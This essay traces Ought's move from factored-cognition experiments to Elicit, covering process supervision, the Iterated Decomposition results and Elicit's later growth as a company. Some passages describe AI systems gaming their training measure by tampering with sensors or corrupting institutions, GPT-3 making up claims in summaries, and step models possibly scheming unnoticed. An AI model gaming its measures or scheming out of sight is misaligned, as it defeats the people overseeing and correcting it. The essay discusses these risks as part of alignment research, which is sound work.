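Before anyone played Relay, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had predicted that one hard Project Euler problem would take Relay players more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He expected players to be able to develop clever strategies, but only after a long time. Shah was more hopeful about machines, because a tree that uses one AI model for every worker has to develop its procedures only once, whereas an organisation of people has to train every member to work together. Wentworth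 agreed that this difference was real, and said that if the scheme depended on it, someone should test it with people straight away. Shah also argued that amplification could imitate a far larger organisation than any that exists, but this did not persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Ought's leaders barely engaged with Wentworth's argument. Jungwon Byun, its chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, said that people could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding examples for and against factoring. She wanted to discuss how the field should learn from results, for instance by having researchers register predictions in advance. Wentworth replied that existing organisations provide far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. Stuhlmüller, posting as stuhlmueller, objected to the form of the post, saying that a one-sided rant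 leaves other people to correct it. Neither Byun nor Stuhlmüller disputed Wentworth's claims about Relay.

A few days later, Ought's staff took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum and made a case for decomposition that depended less on what groups of people can do. They argued that if small models each do one step, and nobody trains the whole chain to win a final judge's approval, people can check that each step does what it should. They also named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were still interested in the idea.

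Replacing the people in Ought's experiments with models would leave the question open. Software can repeat a step quickly, so a twelvefold overhead might be acceptable, and there would be no need to motivate participants to spend their ten minutes tidying the notes. But a model would still have to detect when an argument leaves out something important, and failing to do so was the most common reason Ought's judges accepted false claims.

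## How Ought moved from experiments to Elicit

Elicit began as a tool for forecasters and later became a research assistant. Ought (2020) introduced it in October 2020, about ten months after the factored evaluation experiments ended. Ought started adding language models that December and shifted its focus to researchers in 2021. In September 2023, it made Elicit a separate company.

Ought had been moving towards building a product for some time. When it announced new donations in February 2020, it called itself an "unusual research-product hybrid organization" and said it wanted to help people decide things like whether to buy a house or which job to take. It still worked mostly with human experts, but was designing methods that it hoped would remain effective when machines did the reasoning.

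### Forecasting first

Judgmental forecasting relies on human judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives the example of a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising this month. The company needs to forecast its revenue both with and without the advertising. In the first version of Elicit, forecasters could break a question into parts, attach notes and probabilities, and see the resulting curve. Elicit also calculated what else their numbers implied, which helped them notice inconsistent beliefs.

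Ought chose forecasting for practical reasons. Almost every decision depends on a forecast, few people can afford to hire trained forecasters, and the pandemic had just made many models based on past data useless.

Ought also had an alignment reason for working on forecasting, which it called a proving ground for delegating thinking to machines safely. A system can't learn quickly from ten-year forecasts, and if it only imitates people, it probably won't become much better than they are. Ought thought that going further would need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

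Ought had not given up on factored cognition, but still considered it unproven. The first version of Elicit could not test it because users did nearly all the thinking. Ought planned for Elicit to learn from users' reasoning, then suggest subquestions, and eventually propose whole decompositions for people to check.

### From forecasts to research papers

The first step came in December 2020, when Byun, posting as jungofthewon, invited LessWrong readers to try new Elicit features that used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time (*Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, 2020). A user could give Elicit a few examples of a small task, and Elicit would repeat it across thousands of publications. One ready-made task was to split a vague query into more concrete subquestions.

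During 2021 Ought shifted its focus from forecasters to researchers. Ought argued that a shortage of good research was holding back important progress, and that researchers cared about how they reached their conclusions. It began with literature reviews, which Elicit carried out as a chain of about ten subtasks, including searching, summarising and classifying.

*The plan for Elicit*, which Ought published in 2022 after about seven months' work on literature reviews, reports that Elicit had more than 1,500 users a month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be very disappointed if Elicit disappeared. But GPT-3 sometimes made up claims when summarising abstracts for Elicit, even though it had the whole abstract to work from. Ought described this as an example of a "capable but unaligned" model. Further training brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which Ought's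 staff still considered unacceptable.

Ought explained most fully why it preferred a product in its *AMA*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its staff recalled that choosing a task for the human experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether factored cognition had failed or whether they should have picked a simpler task. The findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". With a product, they knew which tasks mattered and got feedback sooner.

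This is a good reason to want real users, but a product isn't necessarily a good experiment, because users want answers, and the best way to improve those may have nothing to do with decomposition. Ought's staff acknowledged that they had learned nothing new about alignment from some useful features, and that a bigger model was sometimes the best way to fix a problem. They added that they would probably find it harder to make good choices if Ought were a for-profit.

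By then about 10,000 people used Elicit each month and Ought had ten staff. In November, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) appealed to web developers, designers and product managers to work on AI safety, a field they might have thought was only for machine-learning specialists.

### The case for supervising process

Ought explained the thinking behind Elicit's design in Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), which contrasts two ways of building an AI system. In an outcome-based system, developers score the final result and adjust all the parts together to raise the score. In a process-based system, developers split the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step.

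Their example of the first kind is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Training adjusts all its parts together to win games, so even the part that looks like a model of the world need not represent anything a person would recognise. Their example of the second kind is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar launches to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

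A literature review can work in the same way. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them might first decide what benefit they want and search for studies. They would then check whether each study was a randomised trial, how likely it was to be biased and whether its participants were like them. They would discard studies that failed these checks and summarise the rest, or broaden the question and search again if none remained.

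Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons for preferring process. The first is that if AI learns only from results, it will improve faster at holding people's attention than at helping them make wise decisions. It's easy to collect results on whether a video keeps people watching, but slow or impossible to collect them on long-range forecasts, policy decisions or alignment research.

The second is the worry, which also motivates amplification, that a system may game whatever measure it is trained on. A very capable system might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions to raise its score. Training each part separately reduces the opportunity for this.

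Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the work was urgent because it would be hard to go back to process-based systems. A team that starts with separate steps can nearly always improve its results by training them all together, but the steps then lose their original meaning. They acknowledged that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing. They hoped that an advanced process-based system could avoid it by having one component reject any change that made the others harder to understand.

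One reader didn't see why the people running such a system would include that part, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to be the cheaper option. A company building a robot arm, for example, could reuse a general vision network instead of training its own. Someone replied that the people in charge would also worry about a system that did well in training and then failed in unfamiliar conditions.

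Another reader doubted that process-based systems stay easier to check as they grow. Software with thousands of lines also fails in ways nobody predicted, so people might do better to spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome. Ought's judges had missed gaps in arguments, which lends this doubt some support.

### Iterated decomposition

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried process supervision on questions that Elicit's users ask about research papers. They worked as follows:

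1. A developer splits the task into a few steps that a language model can do, such as finding the most relevant part of a paper and then answering from it.
2. The developer runs these steps on papers for which people have already written the correct answers.
3. The developer, or a language model, compares the two sets of answers.
4. Where an answer is wrong, the developer looks through the record of every step to find the one that failed.
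5. The developer improves that step, perhaps by splitting it again or giving the model more of the paper, and returns to step 2.

For step 4, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), free software that displays a program's steps as a tree. The developer can open any branch to see the model's input and output, much as one could open a workspace in Mosaic.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method answered from the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and it got 14 of 48 trials wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the method had missed the paragraph where this was clearest. Stuhlmüller, who ran this study, tried two remedies. The first identified the groups of participants and checked whether any of them had received a placebo. The second answered the question from each paragraph and combined the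 answers.

Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the second remedy, although the first was closer to how a careful reader would reason. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, getting only two fewer trials right than the final method. It did much worse at describing the placebo, with 10% correct against the final method's 65%.

Another task was to report how well participants in each group had kept to their treatment. To find the relevant paragraphs, Reppert and colleagues measured how strongly the model expected to reply that the answer was not in the paragraph. If that reply consists of t tokens (words or parts of words) x₁ to xₜ, the score is

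exp[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the paragraph, the question and the tokens before it. This is a kind of average probability. A low score suggests that the paragraph does contain the answer.

Choosing paragraphs this way raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model some answers written by experts raised it to 70%. Other additions didn't help. When the model also had to reread the chosen paragraphs and discard those it didn't need, accuracy fell back to 54%.

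| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best method | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What the placebo was | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments a paper reports | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups each experiment had | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

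The last row is the most encouraging, because the method had been developed on medical trials and still worked in another field. Some of the other samples are small. The improvement in describing placebos, for instance, was from 5 to 13 correct answers.

This clearly worked as a way of building a better product. It is weaker evidence for process supervision as a safety method, because the developers always had the correct answers. The hard case for alignment is when nobody knows the answer and people can judge only the steps. The study also didn't test whether workers with little context can manage a whole problem, since a developer who could see everything designed the steps.

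Reppert and colleagues explained that splitting helped mostly by letting the model use long texts. That advantage may shrink as models get better at reading a whole paper at once. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless developers had much better tools for it.

### Elicit becomes a company

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as profit. Most of the staff moved too, and Ought kept a stake in the company. Three board members with no conflicts of interest in the new company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Christiano had, however, been one of Ought's largest donors. The three believed that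 Elicit could raise more money and grow faster as a company, and that the stake made the sale prudent for Ought.

Elicit raised $9 million from investors and reported more than 200,000 users a month. A year earlier, Ought had only been experimenting with asking researchers for donations and considering more commercial spin-offs.

It's less clear who funded Ought between 2021 and the sale. Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation*, a record of the LTFF's April 2019 grant, also lists $542,000 in July 2021, $5 million in May 2022 for work on Elicit, and $358,000 in January 2023, but it doesn't name the donors. If the figures are right, they total $5.9 million, well above the $3.8 million Ought announced in 2020, so charitable money probably paid for much of what the company bought.

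### Elicit in 2026

Elicit raised $22 million in its next funding round, in February 2025, at a valuation of $100 million. At the time, it had more than 400,000 users a month and said it would expand beyond academic research. Simplify, a job site, reported in 2026 that Elicit claimed 5 million users, but this seems to be everyone who has ever signed up, so it isn't comparable with the monthly figures.

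In August 2026, Elicit introduced a new version of its Research Agent, which gathers evidence from scientific papers, the web and a customer's own files and turns it into reports, analyses or slides. In September it added a feature that lets the agent look for new evidence on a schedule and update earlier work. Ought's mission had been to automate and scale open-ended reasoning. In 2023 Elicit described its own mission as scaling up good reasoning, and it now states it as "to scale up good reasoning for high-stakes decisions".

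By its own account, Elicit still splits up tasks. In December 2025, it described its agent as breaking a request into "a systematic program" and running it. Its tool for systematic reviews has separate stages, and in May 2026 Elicit reported scores of 95% for finding studies, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data, measured on 994 reviews by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It also says users can audit every step.

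This doesn't establish that Elicit is process-based in Stuhlmüller and Byun's sense, which depends on how a system is trained as well as whether it works in steps. Elicit says it trained the software around its agent to avoid reasoning mistakes, which could mean training on the steps, on the final reports or on both. Reppert and colleagues also warned that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its answer. One can be surer that the displayed reasoning produced the answer if a later step sees only what the earlier step wrote and has no other way to work out the answer.

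### Did the turn serve alignment?

In October 2023, Elicit named two main contributions to AI safety: helping people reason better and developing process supervision. By 2022, researchers at CSET, a think tank that studies technology and security, had already cited Elicit in three publications, and at least 8% of its users had ties to effective altruism or the related rationality community. Ought took regular use as a sign that the tool was valuable, but said it couldn't yet make stronger claims about Elicit's effect on people's reasoning.

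The second contribution depends on other developers following Elicit's example. In the 2022 session, Ought said it wanted to prove that there was a safer way to do complex tasks, one that others would adopt out of self-interest. In February 2024, Elicit called cases where making AI safer also makes it immediately more valuable "alignment windfalls".

A participant in the session raised the opposite worry, that Ought seemed to be building exactly what people feared, an AI that could plan its way through vague, complicated problems. Ought's staff answered that the danger lay in having such abilities without knowing how to direct them. The participant then asked whether the models doing the individual steps might themselves be misaligned. The staff said that smaller models were less likely to be scheming unnoticed and that narrow tasks were easier to test. To find out whether a study was double-blind,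 for example, one model might only have to check whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo.

The answer about narrow tasks still holds up fairly well. The answer about small models was already less convincing, because the best methods in the 2023 paper used one of OpenAI's large models. In a later podcast, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Byun and Stuhlmüller discussed the changes between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

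Someone else asked whether Elicit would also speed up research on AI capabilities. Nobody seems to have answered directly. On misuse, the staff said they could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit.

Ought's work may also have made little difference. Another participant asked whether Elicit was really useful, noting that many startups had tried to build AI for researchers, going back to IBM's Watson. Simplify now lists research agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a threat to Elicit's prices. Researchers would almost certainly have AI assistants today even if Ought had never existed. This weakens both the case that Elicit did much good and the fear that it did much harm by advancing capabilities. It matters more whether Elicit led other developers to build systems with steps that people can check, and there is little public evidence that it did.

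Wage, Habryka and the LTFF's other managers don't seem to have published any later view of Ought or Elicit. Ozzie Gooen had made a relevant point, though, when he explained in the discussion of the April 2019 grants why he didn't plan to turn his own forecasting project into a business. He wrote that in almost all cases "experimental and charitable desires become pushed aside in order to optimize for profits". He had hoped that his earlier software, Guesstimate, could both make money and help effective altruists, but he found that the realistic way to sell it was as a tool for a single industry, such as real estate.

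Gooen's point about selling to particular industries fits Elicit's history better than profit does, though he wasn't predicting what would happen to Ought. In 2020 people used Elicit to share forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. By April 2026 the company had held more than 500 conversations with large pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers, and that August it released a benchmark called BioDecisionBench with its new agent. Profit can't explain why Ought's experiments ended, because they ended almost four years before Elicit became a company.

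The company's legal form and stated mission still reflect Ought's charitable aim, but there is much less sign of its experimental aim. Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do very little for several years after the sale, and said the nonprofit might resume its work if Elicit made money for its investors.
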